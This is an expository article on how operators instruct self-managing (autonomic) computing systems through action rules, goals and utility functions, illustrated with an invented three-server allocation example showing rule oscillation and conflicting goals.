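# Action, goal and utility-function policies: how operators instruct self-managing computing systems

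## Autonomic managers and the policies that instruct them

In autonomic computing, software installs, tunes, repairs and defends computer systems, work that staff would otherwise do by hand, while people still decide what the systems should achieve. IBM named the approach in 2001. The operator (called the "administrator" in many papers) is the person who runs such a system and instructs the software through policies. A policy can be a rule that names an action, a statement of which states of the system are acceptable, or a function that assigns a number to every state. These types leave very different amounts for the software to work out, so they give the operator different kinds of control.

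### Why IBM wanted systems to manage themselves

Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced the idea of autonomic computing in March 2001, in an address at Harvard to the National Academy of Engineers. IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing*, published that October, argued more fully that enormous improvements in chips, storage and networks had made systems too complex for people to handle. Some operating environments had over 30 million lines of code, written by more than 4,000 programmers. Firms were connecting such environments to each other and to the Internet, and each connection created dependencies that somebody had to understand.

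IBM's case for self-managing systems was partly about staffing. It expected demand for skilled computing staff to more than double within six years, and it cited estimates that a world with a billion people online would need over 200 million of them, close to the population of the United States. As a precedent, it pointed to AT&T's automatic switching, which dates from the 1920s and let the telephone network grow without a matching growth in switchboard operators. But IBM also argued that hiring would not be enough, because interacting applications require decisions faster than any person can make them.

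IBM was hoping to sell the remedy, and it credited the figure of 200 million only to "some estimates". A later chart is consistent with its diagnosis. Kephart (2005), in *Autonomic Computing Research Challenges*, a set of conference slides, showed the cost of managing and administering servers growing by 10 percent a year, against 3 percent for spending on new ones. The numbers came from a July 2004 report by the market-research firm IDC, and the chart runs to 2008, so some of that growth was a forecast. Other vendors had reached a similar diagnosis. Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, lists Hewlett-Packard's Adaptive Enterprise and Microsoft's Dynamic Systems as related efforts.

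IBM modeled its remedy on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat, temperature and digestion without conscious effort, leaving a person free to think about other things. Similarly, a business owner should be able to set a policy, on security for example, and let the system work out the details. IBM admitted that engineers would have to build systems more complex than the existing ones to make computing simpler for the people who run it.

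### Self-management and the control loop

Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, turned the manifesto into a research agenda. Both worked at IBM's Watson Research Center, and they defined autonomic computing as systems that can manage themselves when administrators give them high-level objectives. Self-management, in their account, has four aspects:

- Self-configuration: a new component registers itself, finds the others it needs, and the rest of the system adjusts.
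- Self-optimization: the system keeps tuning its own parameters, of which a large database may have hundreds that few people know how to set.
- Self-healing: the system detects, diagnoses and repairs faults that now take teams of programmers weeks.
- Self-protection: the system defends itself against attacks and cascading failures, and acts on early warnings of them.

Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system upgrade that installs five new software modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find faulty output in three of them, and the system returns to the old version. A diagnostic component then uses log files and a map of module dependencies to infer which of the three caused the trouble, and sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code. People are still involved, but they learn of the problem after the system has contained it. Kephart and Chess expected people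 to hand over control in stages. Software would at first only gather information, later suggest actions, and finally make the lower-level decisions itself as people came to trust it.

Self-managing systems are built from autonomic managers. An autonomic manager is software that monitors part of a computing system and adjusts it without step-by-step instruction. That part may be a printer, a server, a database or something much larger. Kephart and Chess described the manager as a loop of four stages that share a store of knowledge. The manager monitors the part and its surroundings by collecting measurements. It analyzes the measurements, for instance to establish that response times are rising because more users have arrived. It then plans a change and executes the plan. The change alters the measurements, and the loop runs again.

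Loops that run at different speeds can be layered. *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*, by Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, describes a prototype data centre at IBM in which each application has a manager that resets its controls within seconds when demand shifts. A higher-level manager, the resource arbiter, divides shared servers among the applications. It works on a scale of minutes, because moving a server means clearing out its current work, changing its connections and perhaps installing new software.

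Four terms help describe where a policy enters the loop. A *state* describes the system at a given moment. Walsh and colleagues treat it as a list of attributes, such as response time or throughput, that the manager measures or computes from measurements. An *action* is a change the manager can make, such as resizing a buffer or changing the number of servers an application has. The *service level* is the quality of service that users receive, and a *performance model* is the manager's estimate of the service level that given control settings (C), resources (R) and demand (D) will produce. Walsh and colleagues write the model as a function S(C, R, D). Developers may find it hard to write an accurate model of a complicated application in advance, so the prototype's design allows the manager to learn one from its own observations.

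*Policy* is the hardest of these terms to define. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing*, by White, Hanson and colleagues, defines a policy as a representation, in a standard form, of desired behaviours or of constraints on behaviour. Kephart and Chess at one point define it more narrowly, saying that policies specify what people desire and not how to accomplish it. Yet they also list rules as a usual form of policy, and an "if this, do that" rule specifies how. The broader sense is more useful, in which a policy is any instruction from a person that guides a manager's behaviour. A policy guides the manager mainly at the planning stage, where the manager must choose one of many possible changes.

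### Actions, goals and utilities

In *An artificial intelligence perspective on autonomic computing policies*, a paper for an IEEE workshop on policies, Kephart and Walsh (2004) divided policies into action policies, goal policies and utility functions. Later work on autonomic computing keeps returning to this classification. Kephart (2011), in *The Utility of Utility*, illustrates it with a diagram credited to the 2004 paper. Three arrows, for the actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, lead from the system's current state S to the possible next states σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃. Each next state has a value beside it, V₁, V₂ or V₃.

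In an action policy, the operator specifies a condition and the action to take when it holds, but not the states that could result or their values. White and colleagues give the example of a rule that increases an application's share of the processor by 5 percent whenever response time exceeds 2 seconds. A manager with this policy must be able to measure response time and change the share, but it does not need a model of what the increase will do.

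With a goal policy, the operator specifies which next states are acceptable but not which action to take. White and colleagues give the example of a response time that must not exceed 2 seconds. The manager must work out which action leads to an acceptable state, so it needs a performance model or some other means of planning. If σ₁ and σ₃ are both acceptable, the policy does not rank them, and the manager can choose either.

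A utility function assigns a number to every possible state, and the manager looks for the feasible state with the highest number. A state is feasible if the system can reach it with the resources and demand it has. The manager needs a model and an optimization method for this search. Walsh and colleagues note that the number can be in any suitable unit and is most often money. White and colleagues would also accept a ranking of states without numbers.

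In *Characterizing Problems for Realizing Policies in Self-Adaptive and Self-Managing Systems*, Balasubramanian, Desmarais and colleagues trace the scheme of action, goal and utility-function policies to work on rational agents in artificial intelligence, particularly the division of agents into reflex, goal-based and utility-based. An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. In the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call an agent rational if it does the right thing, which they define, as a first approximation, as whatever will make the agent most successful.

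A reflex agent matches what it perceives against condition-action rules and acts at once. A goal-based agent considers what each action would lead to and picks one that reaches its goal. A utility-based agent also compares the outcomes, so it can choose between two ways of reaching a goal or between goals it cannot reach together. An autonomic manager can work in any of these ways, depending on whether the operator gives it rules (an action policy), a goal (a goal policy) or a utility function (a utility-function policy).

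A reflex agent does not weigh outcomes because its designer has already done so. Balasubramanian and colleagues observe that an operator who writes an action policy likewise judges the recommended action to be better than the alternatives in the given state, and hopes that it will also turn out well for the system as a whole. Every rule therefore depends on a preference over states and a rough performance model, both of which stay in the operator's head. A colleague who inherits the rule about 5 percent of the processor cannot tell from its text whether the operator cared about 2 seconds itself or used that figure as a convenient sign of something else.

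White and colleagues rank the kinds of policy by power, with action policies at the bottom and utility functions at the top. They call goal policies more powerful than action policies because whoever sets a goal does not need to know in detail how the system works internally. This is a fair use of the word, but it measures how much work a policy saves its author, who may still be unable to predict the results.

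### Four meanings of control

In lecture slides, IBM (2004) described policies as controlling the behaviour of the autonomic manager. "Control" can mean at least four things here, and an operator may have one kind of control without the others. This division is meant to aid explanation and does not come from IBM's papers or the Kephart-Walsh framework.

An operator has control, in one sense, if she can tell the manager what she wants. If she wants to keep customers from giving up and leaving, but the policy language only lets her set processor shares, she can't fully express that goal to the manager.

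An operator has control in another sense if she can foresee what the manager will do before she switches the policy on. Kephart treats this as a separate need from expressing goals, and says people will have to both specify their objectives naturally and visualize the likely effect. The effect of a single rule is easy to foresee unless other rules fire at the same moment and conflict with it.

An operator, like a taxi passenger who names only the station, can get the result she wants without knowing how it is reached. The form of an instruction determines less about the result than one might expect. Balasubramanian and colleagues studied a greedy procedure for allocating resources to servers, which takes the best next step without looking further ahead. It reaches the best possible allocation when each resource adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever else the server already has. When additional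 resources bring diminishing returns, it achieves at least half of the best possible total.

Finally, control can mean the ability to trace an error and correct it. When the system misbehaves, the fault may lie in the policy, the performance model or a measurement, and the operator has to find out which before she can fix it. Kephart and Chess expected errors to be very hard to trace and correct when they lie in policies, which affect the system's behaviour indirectly.

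### An invented example: three servers

Suppose that a trading application and a set of batch jobs share three servers. Customers wait for the trading application to respond. The batch jobs, which might be overnight reports, should still finish, but nobody is waiting for them. A resource arbiter decides how many servers the trading application gets, and the batch jobs get the rest. The example and its numbers are invented.

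When trading has n servers and receives D requests a second, its average response time in milliseconds is

response time = 1000 / (100 − D/n)

Each server can complete 100 requests a second and receives D/n, so its spare capacity is 100 − D/n. As spare capacity shrinks, response time rises, slowly at first and then very steeply. If D/n reaches 100, the application is overloaded, requests accumulate, and the formula no longer applies. The formula describes the simplest queue in queueing theory. Real managers can use models of this family, and Kephart describes an application manager that uses a queueing model to predict how performance would change with more or fewer servers.

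The operator wants trading to respond in 30 milliseconds or less. At 50 requests a second, one server responds in 1000 / (100 − 50) = 20 ms, so the batch jobs keep the other two. If demand rises to 120 requests a second, one server is overloaded, but two each receive 60 requests a second and respond in 1000 / (100 − 60) = 25 ms. That leaves one server for the batch jobs.

| Servers for trading | Servers for batch jobs | Response time at D = 50 | Response time at D = 120 |
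|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 20 ms | overloaded |
| 2 | 1 | 13.3 ms | 25 ms |
| 3 | 0 | 12 ms | 16.7 ms |

The 30 ms limit holds as long as each server receives no more than about 66.7 requests a second, so one server can handle up to 66 requests a second, two can handle up to 133, and three up to 200.

In this example, a state consists of trading's response time and the number of servers left for the batch jobs. The arbiter can move a server from the batch jobs to trading or back, and the formula is the performance model. An operator with an action policy might tell the arbiter to move one server from the batch jobs to trading whenever response time exceeds 30 ms. With a goal policy, she would give it only the 30 ms limit. With a utility function, she would have to assign a value, perhaps in dollars per hour, to every combination of response time and batch servers, including undesirable ones.

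## The case for action policies

An operator who tells the arbiter to move a server to trading whenever response time exceeds 30 ms has already made the decision. The arbiter only has to detect when the condition is met. This makes an action policy easy to inspect. A colleague can read the rule, predict what the arbiter will do at 31 ms, and test the prediction with a reading of 31 ms.

Rules also suit the way experienced staff work. *Coeus*, an IBM report on self-managing systems (Uttamchandani and Talcott, 2003), describes administrators as repeatedly monitoring the system, deciding on a change and tuning a setting. To decide, they look at the state of the system, shortlist the changes that could work, and choose by rules of thumb drawn from manuals and experience. For example, they know that keeping extra copies of data makes sense when most requests only read it and there is capacity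 to spare. A rule that pairs a condition with an action can capture much of this knowledge. One rule in the report switches copying on when the ratio of reads to writes exceeds 0.9.

A manager that follows rules needs no performance model. Calinescu's *General-Purpose Autonomic Computing Framework User Guide* (2009) documents GPAC, a free policy engine that accepts both action policies and utility functions. An action policy in GPAC gives new values for certain settings and the condition under which they apply. A utility-function policy also needs a table of predictions. In the guide's example, the table gives a service's response time for each combination of workload and processor share, and filling it took repeated tests across the full range of both. Rules can also work with little information about the system's current state. *Policy Definition and Usage Scenarios for Self-Managing Systems*,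 an introductory book chapter from InformIT, notes that a policy can use a few attributes of a system even when nobody knows its full state.

For some jobs, a rule is clearly the right choice. InformIT gives the example of a rule that shuts a system down when its temperature exceeds 95 degrees Celsius. Few people would want the manager to weigh alternatives at that point. Similarly, a 1994 US law requires banks to report deposits of $10,000 or more. Because the law prescribes the report itself, the bank's system has no better outcome to look for. Rules also run efficiently, which is why, as Kephart notes, engineers typically use them to analyze the many events that monitoring produces.

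### From event to action

Many rules take the event-condition-action form, in which the manager tests a condition when an event occurs and performs an action if the condition is true. *The Ponder Policy Specification Language* (Damianou, Dulay and colleagues, 2000) sets out a notation for such rules, developed at Imperial College London. In one example, the event is three consecutive failed logins with the same user ID. The rule requires the region's security administrator, which can be software, to disable that user's account and then log the ID. Optional clauses can add a condition, such as certain hours of the day, and specify what should happen if the actions fail.

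IBM's Autonomic Computing Policy Language (ACPL) divides a rule a little differently. *Policy-Based Management of Networked Computing Systems* (Agrawal, Lee and Lobo, 2005) describes it as part of PMAC, IBM's general platform for policies. Each ACPL policy has a condition, one or more actions, a priority and a role. The role specifies where the policy is relevant, such as on mail servers. The priority is a whole number, and when two applicable policies call for incompatible actions, the one with the higher number takes precedence. The event is not part of the rule, and evaluation starts either when the managed resource requests guidance or on a schedule.

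Suppose the operator writes the 30 ms rule in ACPL. When evaluation starts, the autonomic manager reads trading's response time through a sensor, an interface that exposes the state of the managed resource. It substitutes the reading, say 34 ms, for the variable in the condition and finds that 34 > 30 is true. It then carries out the move through an effector, an interface for making changes. At 28 ms the condition is false and the manager does nothing.

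How readable a policy is depends on its notation. ACPL uses XML, a markup format meant mainly for machines. In ACPL, a condition that selects one vendor's core switches, except those with 16 ports, takes more than 20 lines. Agrawal and colleagues show the same condition on one line in SPL, a simpler language that PMAC translates into ACPL. However, SPL offers only some of ACPL's functions.

A rule is also easy to audit if the engine keeps records. GPAC checks its policies at a fixed interval, and its log can list the resources each policy covers, the result of testing the condition, and every setting the engine changed. For an action policy, those entries fully explain each change. For a utility-function policy, they would show the settings chosen, but Calinescu lists no entry for the alternatives the engine rejected.

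### Two clear rules that oscillate

The operator with three servers has a rule for taking servers, the existing 30 ms rule (Rule A), but also needs one for giving them back (Rule B). When trading's response time is below 15 ms, Rule B returns one server to the batch jobs, unless it is trading's last.

At 50 requests a second, trading has one server and responds in 20 ms, so neither rule fires. When demand rises to 120, the server is overloaded, its response time climbs past 30 ms, and Rule A adds another server. Two servers respond in 25 ms, which lies between the thresholds, so trading keeps both. If demand falls back to 50, the two servers respond in 13.3 ms and Rule B removes one.

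The rules have a small flaw. If trading holds three servers when demand is 120, it responds in 16.7 ms. That is not below 15 ms, so Rule B does not fire and the batch jobs get nothing, although two servers would be enough for trading. An operator who notices the waste might raise Rule B's threshold to 26 ms, which still looks safely under the 30 ms limit. Rule B then takes the third server away, and response time rises to 25 ms. Because this is still below the new threshold, Rule B fires again and leaves trading with one overloaded server. Rule A then gives trading back its second server, response time returns to 25 ms, and Rule B takes the server away again. The system keeps moving the same server back and forth, and every move is slow.

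The threshold that frees the third server at 120 requests a second has to be above 16.7 ms. Even 17 ms causes trouble elsewhere, as the response-time formula shows for demand up to 200 requests a second:

| Rule B returns a server below | Demand at which the server moves back and forth |
|---|---|
| 15 ms | none |
| 17 ms | 67 to 82 requests a second |
| 26 ms | 67 to 123 and 134 to 184 requests a second |

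No value for Rule B both recovers the idle server and keeps the system steady at every level of demand. Each rule is clear on its own, and an operator could not detect the problem from the wording of either one.

### Finding conflicts and loops

Software can detect some conflicts between rules before the rules take effect. PMAC does this in a step called ratification, which compares a new policy with the existing ones. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two rules for telnet, a way of logging in to a remote machine. One assigns low service quality to connections that arrive after 5 p.m., and the other assigns high quality to connections from headquarters. A connection from headquarters at 6 p.m. satisfies both conditions. The conflict check looks for such cases by testing whether the two conditions can be true together.

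Ratification includes two other checks. A dominance check finds policies that add nothing, such as one requiring passwords longer than 4 characters when another already requires more than 6. A coverage check finds gaps, such as Internet addresses that no firewall rule covers. Such checks are computationally hard in general, so IBM's software handles only common kinds of condition, including comparisons on a single variable, time intervals, text patterns and linear constraints. When it reports a conflict, the policy author has to disable a policy or set priorities, and a badly chosen priority can force her to renumber many older policies.

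Rules A and B would pass the conflict check with either threshold, because no response time is both above 30 ms and below 26 ms. The problem arises because moving a server changes the response time, an effect that a check comparing only conditions and actions cannot detect.

Aib and Boutaba (2007), in *On Leveraging Policy-Based Management for Maximizing Business Profit*, encountered the same problem with a very similar pair of rules. They studied a provider that hosts web applications and owes its customers credits when availability falls short. One rule adds a server to an application when its load reaches an upper threshold, and the other releases a server when load drops to a lower one. Load is the number of current connections divided by the number the application's servers can handle.

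Aib and Boutaba examined the rules by hand for conflicting actions, deadlocks, loops, erratic behaviour and rules that could never fire. The only conflict they expected was two applications asking for the last free server, in which case one has to wait. They accepted this because the provider saves money by not reserving servers for every customer's peak. They worried more about mistyped thresholds. If an operator sets the release threshold above the add threshold and no free servers are left, rising load can reach the release threshold and cause the application to lose a server. This increases the load on the remaining servers, and the releases can continue until only one is left. They therefore required the add threshold to be higher than the release threshold.

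That was not enough. Some randomly generated simulations, with thresholds that met every stated requirement, fell into an endless loop of adding and releasing a server. Aib and Boutaba had missed it until they watched the simulations run. They then worked out when it happens. Suppose an application has z servers and its load reaches the add threshold *a*. The new server spreads the same connections over z + 1 servers, so

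new load = *a* × z / (z + 1)

If the new load is at or below the release threshold *r*, the release rule fires immediately. To prevent this, *a*/*r* must be greater than 1 + 1/z. The requirement is strictest when z = 1, because a second server halves the load, and it then becomes

*a* > 2*r*

When an application has two servers, releasing one doubles the load on the other, which leads to the same condition. Aib and Boutaba call this condition necessary and sufficient, which is right for an application that can shrink to one server. If an application never has fewer than ten servers, *a* only has to be about 10 percent above *r* under their formula.

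The three-server example fits the result. A response time of 30 ms corresponds to 66.7 requests a second per server, and 15 ms corresponds to 33.3, exactly half. Half is just enough, because Rules A and B fire only when response time has passed a threshold, not when it reaches one. A threshold of 26 ms corresponds to 61.5 requests a second, which is far too close to 66.7.

A wide gap has a cost, because an application keeps servers it barely uses, and in Aib and Boutaba's simulations the two thresholds had a strong effect on profit. Choosing safe thresholds takes the rough performance model that stays in a rule-writer's head, since she has to know how load responds to another server. (Software can also derive rules from a utility function, in which case the model goes into the derivation.)

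### Objections from complexity, and Polus

Kephart expects rule sets to be large and experts to need help writing them, partly because a useful condition may combine measurements from several components. He also reports on an IBM team that observed system administrators at work. Even a rule that sounds easy to program, such as patching the operating system every four months, needs exceptions, because there are reasons to postpone an update, such as doubts about compatibility or a system too busy to take down. The author has to write in each exception for the rule to behave sensibly.

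The most detailed criticism of rules comes from storage research. *Polus* (Uttamchandani, Voruganti and colleagues, 2004) argues that even experts struggle with event-condition-action rules. The rule's writer must choose what to watch from a long list of measurements, set thresholds that allow for how those measurements interact, and select one remedy among several. One sample rule says that if more than 20 percent of a client's requests miss its cache and the workload is sequential, the system should fetch 4 more objects ahead of time. The writer has to use judgement to set both numbers. *Polus* adds that vendors can't simply ship a set of rules with their products, because such rules are brittle and customers' workloads and equipment change.

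With Polus, the proposed alternative, the administrator supplies rules of thumb, for example that prefetching (reading data before anyone requests it) improves throughput, needs memory and works best for sequential workloads. A learning component records what happens after each change and estimates the thresholds. When the system misses a performance goal, a reasoning component looks for actions whose requirements are met and whose predicted effects would help. If several qualify, it simulates a few steps ahead before choosing.

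Uttamchandani and colleagues tested Polus against rules on a simulated file system in which clients reach shared disks over a network. The system could take four actions: prefetching, copying data to another volume, backing it up, and changing how often it writes modified data to disk. The 76 rules filled 7 pages, while the description for Polus fits in a table with four entries.

When throughput was 80 megabytes a second against a goal of 100 and only prefetching suited the situation, Polus generally chose the same action as the rules. However, it had to reach the right amount in steps, whereas the rules had it from the start. Polus did badly when two remedies, prefetching and copying, looked alike. Prefetching was useless because the workload was mostly random, but Polus had not yet learned how sequential a workload must be for prefetching to help. It tried prefetching first and turned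 to copying only after throughput fell further. Uttamchandani and colleagues concede that with many more actions Polus might never settle.

The rules failed where actions affected each other. In one test, the system had to raise throughput from 80 to 100 megabytes a second and cut latency from 6 to 4.5 ms. The rules had already used memory for prefetching and did not have enough left to meet the latency goal, whereas Polus considers actions in combination. In another test, the system had four hours in which to run a backup. The rules started it at once and triggered a series of further actions, while Polus looked ahead and delayed it. When a workload changed from sequential to random, both approaches could undo the earlier prefetching, but the rule-based approach needed extra rules to do so.

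This is decent evidence that rules handle interactions poorly, and weaker evidence that they are too hard to write. Uttamchandani and colleagues took the rules' thresholds from earlier runs and assumed they were correct, so the test could not show how rules perform when thresholds become outdated. They did not time any administrators, and the case for complexity is based on page counts. The Polus table also contained numeric thresholds, since it required more than 20 percent of memory for prefetching and a queue longer than 16 requests for copying. The experiment assumed that these descriptions were complete and correct.

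A rule-writer can use the researchers' own work to answer some of their criticism. Uttamchandani and colleagues accept that separate rules could have prevented the chain of actions after the backup. In the earlier Coeus report, Uttamchandani and Talcott call it "complex (but not impossible)" to encode an administrator's decision-making in rules. But every such rule adds to the 7 pages and works only for the settings its author had in mind. PMAC makes rules easier to write by storing templates for recurring policies, and Kephart hopes that machine learning will eventually produce many of the rules. Operators of cloud services still write simple step-scaling rules, which add or remove capacity as a measurement crosses set levels.

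The remaining objection, made by Walsh and colleagues, is that action policies require their writers to know the system at a low level, which is expertise that autonomic computing should make less necessary. A rule-writer can reply that somebody needs this knowledge under any approach, and that whoever writes a Polus description also has to know that prefetching takes memory. According to InformIT, most policy writers in practice still need a partial understanding of how the system carries out a policy. But writing a rule requires more precise knowledge. Before the operator with three servers can choose between 15 ms and 26 ms, she has to know that removing one of two servers doubles the load on the other, and work out how that affects response time.

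## The case for goal policies

With a goal policy, the operator doesn't have to do the calculation behind Rule B. She writes only that trading must respond in 30 ms or less, and the arbiter works out how many servers that takes.

Operators and their customers already describe what they want as targets. In *Business-Driven Optimization of Policy-Based Management solutions*, Aib and Boutaba give an example of an agreement between a hosting provider and a customer that sets a maximum number of simultaneous connections, a minimum monthly availability and an average time for processing requests, but doesn't mention servers. Kephart noted in 2005 that most research on policies still dealt with action policies, but he thought the future lay in goals and utility functions. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, a paper on software that plans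 sequences of actions, say that goals are easier to communicate than utility functions.

People can also check a goal without knowing how the manager works. InformIT describes a policy as a statement of the states a system can or cannot take, which an auditor could test against a snapshot of the system. Even the bank's reporting duty fits this form, because any snapshot that contains a transfer of $10,000 or more must also contain the report. A response-time target also needs an averaging period. One minute at 90 ms breaks a 30 ms limit averaged over that minute but barely changes the average for the day.

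### Configurations and performance targets

Some goals specify a desired configuration, such as five running copies of a program. Kubernetes, which runs software packaged in containers, works largely from goals like this. If two copies crash, the manager counts three still running and starts two more. It needs enough machines to run five copies, but it does not need data on the number of users or the program's response time.

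A performance target such as 30 ms differs from a configuration goal because the configuration that reaches it depends on demand. Suppose the operator sets a configuration goal of two servers for trading. At 120 requests a second, trading responds in 25 ms. At 190, each server receives 95 requests a second and response time rises to 1000 / (100 − 95) = 200 ms, but the system still meets its goal because trading has two servers. The operator had to judge how many servers would serve customers well, much as the author of an action policy does. A performance target leaves that judgement to the manager, which saves the operator more work but carries more risk.

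### From target to action

Suppose the operator gives the arbiter two goals: trading must respond in 30 ms or less, and the batch jobs must have at least one server. Trading has one server when demand rises from 50 to 120 requests a second. The arbiter then goes through these steps:

1. It compares the current state with the goals and finds that trading, now overloaded, misses its target.
2. It lists the available actions, which are to move one server to trading or to move two.
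3. It predicts the result of each action with the performance model. Moving one server gives 25 ms and leaves one for the batch jobs. Moving two gives 16.7 ms and leaves none.
4. It moves one server, the only action that leads to an acceptable state, and resumes measuring.

The arbiter needs to measure again because its model may be wrong. If each server can complete only 90 requests a second, two servers respond in 1000 / (90 − 60) = 33.3 ms. Because the goal specifies a target response time, the arbiter can detect the miss, lower its estimate of each server's capacity, and plan again. Kephart asks for a planner like this, which can handle actions whose effects aren't fully known and replan when a plan fails.

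The two goals also solve a problem that no Rule B threshold could solve safely. When trading holds three servers at 120 requests a second, the batch jobs have none, so the arbiter returns one. It predicts that trading will then respond in 25 ms, which is acceptable, so it does not move the server again.

With three servers, the arbiter can try every allocation. Larger systems have too many combinations for that, so an explicit goal helps the software as well as the operator. Haddawy and Hanks explain that a planner can match the goal against the known effects of each action and build a plan from the actions that contribute to it. If it has only a function for comparing complete outcomes, it may have to construct whole plans and compare them, with no guidance on how to improve a poor one. They also surveyed three planning conferences from the 1990s and found that 55 of the 67 papers that clearly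 defined success defined it simply as reaching a goal. Developers of goal-driven managers therefore had many planning methods to borrow.

### Policy refinement

A manager can follow rules derived from the goal beforehand instead of planning each time. Researchers call this derivation "policy refinement." A contributor to *AppLP* (2017), a dialogue on applications of logic programming, defines it as turning requirements about abstract entities into policies about concrete objects and devices that will achieve the high-level goal.

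Aib and Boutaba refined their hosting agreement by hand because, they wrote, no automated technique existed. They turned its five clauses into thirteen policies on the provider's side. The two rules that add and release servers depend only on load, and a cap on each server's load is used as a substitute for the promised response time. In simulation, these two rules looped endlessly.

Some of the published rules also appear to have their comparisons reversed. One should report that response time has exceeded its limit, but as printed it fires when response time is below the limit. Another should signal that load has dropped far enough to release a server, but it fires when load is at or above the release threshold. Such errors are much harder to spot among thirteen rules than a reversed target in the agreement, which a customer would quickly notice.

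Software can do part of the work of turning a goal into operations. *A goal-based approach to policy refinement* (Bandara, Lupu and colleagues, 2004) describes a method, developed at Imperial College London, that breaks a goal into smaller goals using patterns that logicians have proved correct. The software then works backwards from the desired state, through a diagram of how the system behaves, to find the operations that lead there. A person still has to choose among the possible breakdowns. For example, a network manager that must adapt to rising traffic can divide a link's spare capacity equally, in proportion to existing shares, or in fixed amounts. All three satisfy the goal but treat users differently.

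Numerical settings are harder to derive from a goal than operations are. Given the 30 ms goal, such software might work out that the arbiter should move a server, but it would still need a performance model to find a safe threshold for moving it back. If the system can be measured thoroughly, a table can supply the threshold. Walsh and colleagues built one for their prototype by measuring response time at several levels of demand with one, two and three servers, for 15 minutes each time. They expected this to become infeasible with more kinds of request or more complex arrangements of servers. Methods that run without human help generally work only in narrow areas, while those that apply widely need an expert to describe the system.

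Refinement can also go out of date. *Policy Refinement*, by Craven, Lobo and colleagues, includes re-refinement as a stage after deployment. A 2017 contribution to *AppLP* still described refinement as one of the most difficult questions in policy management, and refining policies while the system runs as a key challenge. In *Software Engineering for Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* (2019), participants in a research seminar reported that translating people's goals for machines took a lot of human work and lost information that would have let the systems perform better.

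### Too many acceptable states, or none

A manager that plans directly from the goals avoids some of these losses, but it can't recover a preference that the goals don't include. The table shows which goals each allocation meets in the three-server example.

| Servers for trading | Servers for batch jobs | D = 50 | D = 120 | D = 190 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | meets both | misses trading goal | misses trading goal |
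| 2 | 1 | meets both | meets both | misses trading goal |
| 3 | 0 | misses batch goal | misses batch goal | misses batch goal |

At 120 requests a second, only one allocation is acceptable, so the goals are enough to determine the choice. At 50, two are acceptable, and the goals provide no basis for choosing between them, although trading responds faster with the second server. Walsh and colleagues object that a goal policy gives the system "no drive towards further improvement".

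This indifference makes the result depend on history. If demand has been 50 all day, trading may still have the single server it started with. If demand rose to 120 at noon and then fell back to 50, trading has two, because the arbiter had no reason to take one back. The policy and the current demand are the same in both cases, but the batch jobs get half as many servers in the second. A developer could sensibly program the arbiter to choose the smallest adequate allocation, but that would be the developer's preference, and the operator might never learn of it.

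At 190 requests a second, no allocation meets both goals. Trading responds in 27.3 ms with all three servers, takes 200 ms with two, and is overloaded with one. The policy classifies all three states as unacceptable and gives the arbiter no way to choose the least bad.

An operator could easily miss this conflict because the wording of the goals doesn't reveal it. The goals are compatible up to 133 requests a second and incompatible above that. Kephart describes a harder case, a database that must answer a given number of queries per minute and also complete a full backup every 24 hours. One component may calculate that queries need 25 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more memory, while another determines that the backup must start at once and run at high priority. Because these results are in different terms, and the components may produce them at different times, the manager may not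 detect the conflict. Turner and Campbell, in *Goals and Conflicts in Telephony*, found that goals for handling Internet calls could conflict at several levels, and developed ways to detect and handle these conflicts.

The arbiter could alert the operator and wait, which keeps the decision with her but is little help at three in the morning, when she may be asleep. It could also refuse some requests, which Walsh and colleagues describe as a common way to meet quality goals. If it refused 57 of the 190 requests each second, two servers could answer the rest within 30 ms and the batch jobs would keep their server. Both goals would be met, but 30 percent of requests would go unanswered because the operator had not written a goal about refusals.

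### Choosing which goal to miss

To choose by itself, the arbiter needs more than the two goals. One option is to rank them by importance, as operators of IBM's mainframe workload manager do. With trading ranked first, the arbiter gives trading all three servers at 190 requests a second, which seems reasonable. But it does the same at 135, where two servers would respond in 30.8 ms. The batch jobs then stop completely to keep trading from missing its goal by less than a millisecond. With the batch jobs ranked first, they keep a server at any demand, and the arbiter has no basis for preferring a 200 ms trading response to an overload, since both miss the trading goal.

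Another option is to maximize the probability of meeting the goals, which only helps when the future is uncertain. Suppose the forecast gives a 99 percent chance of 190 requests a second and a 1 percent chance of 130. Allocating two servers to trading gives a 1 percent chance of meeting both goals, and every other allocation gives none. The arbiter therefore chooses that allocation, and customers almost certainly wait 200 ms.

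Haddawy and Hanks identify the preference behind this choice. They compare maximizing the probability of reaching a goal with maximizing expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If every outcome that meets the goal has the same high utility and every other outcome has the same low utility, then

expected utility = p × high + (1 − p) × low

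where p is the probability of meeting the goal. Expected utility then rises whenever p does, so the two methods agree. Haddawy and Hanks show that a two-valued function like this is the only kind for which they always agree. An operator who minds 200 ms more than 31 ms has different preferences, and maximizing the probability can work against her.

The arbiter could instead minimize the shortfall, which does distinguish near misses from bad ones. But it then has to compare milliseconds with servers. If it adds the raw numbers, a delay of 1 ms counts as much as one missing server. If it uses percentages of each target, a response time of 60 ms, which is 100 percent too long, counts as much as leaving the batch jobs with nothing. The choice of units determines when the batch jobs stop:

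| Method | The batch jobs lose their last server when demand exceeds | Preference it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rank trading first | 133 requests a second | No amount of batch work justifies any delay beyond 30 ms |
| Minimize shortfall in raw units | 135 | 1 ms of delay is as bad as one missing server |
| Minimize shortfall in percentages | 166 | 60 ms is as bad as no batch work |
| Maximize the chance of meeting both goals | never, if demand might still be 133 or less | All misses are equally bad |
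| Rank the batch jobs first | never | No delay to trading justifies stopping the batch jobs |

The operator wrote the same two goals in every row. She may be happy with one of these preferences, but she has expressed it only if she chose the method knowing what it implies.

### Goals that allow partial satisfaction

Haddawy and Hanks propose a way to state such preferences explicitly while keeping the goals. Each goal has a function that measures how fully an outcome satisfies it. In one of their examples, delivering three tons of rocks to a depot is better than delivering two, but delivering less than two is useless. Another function covers resources such as fuel or money, and each function has a weight for its importance. In the simplest version, the planner multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

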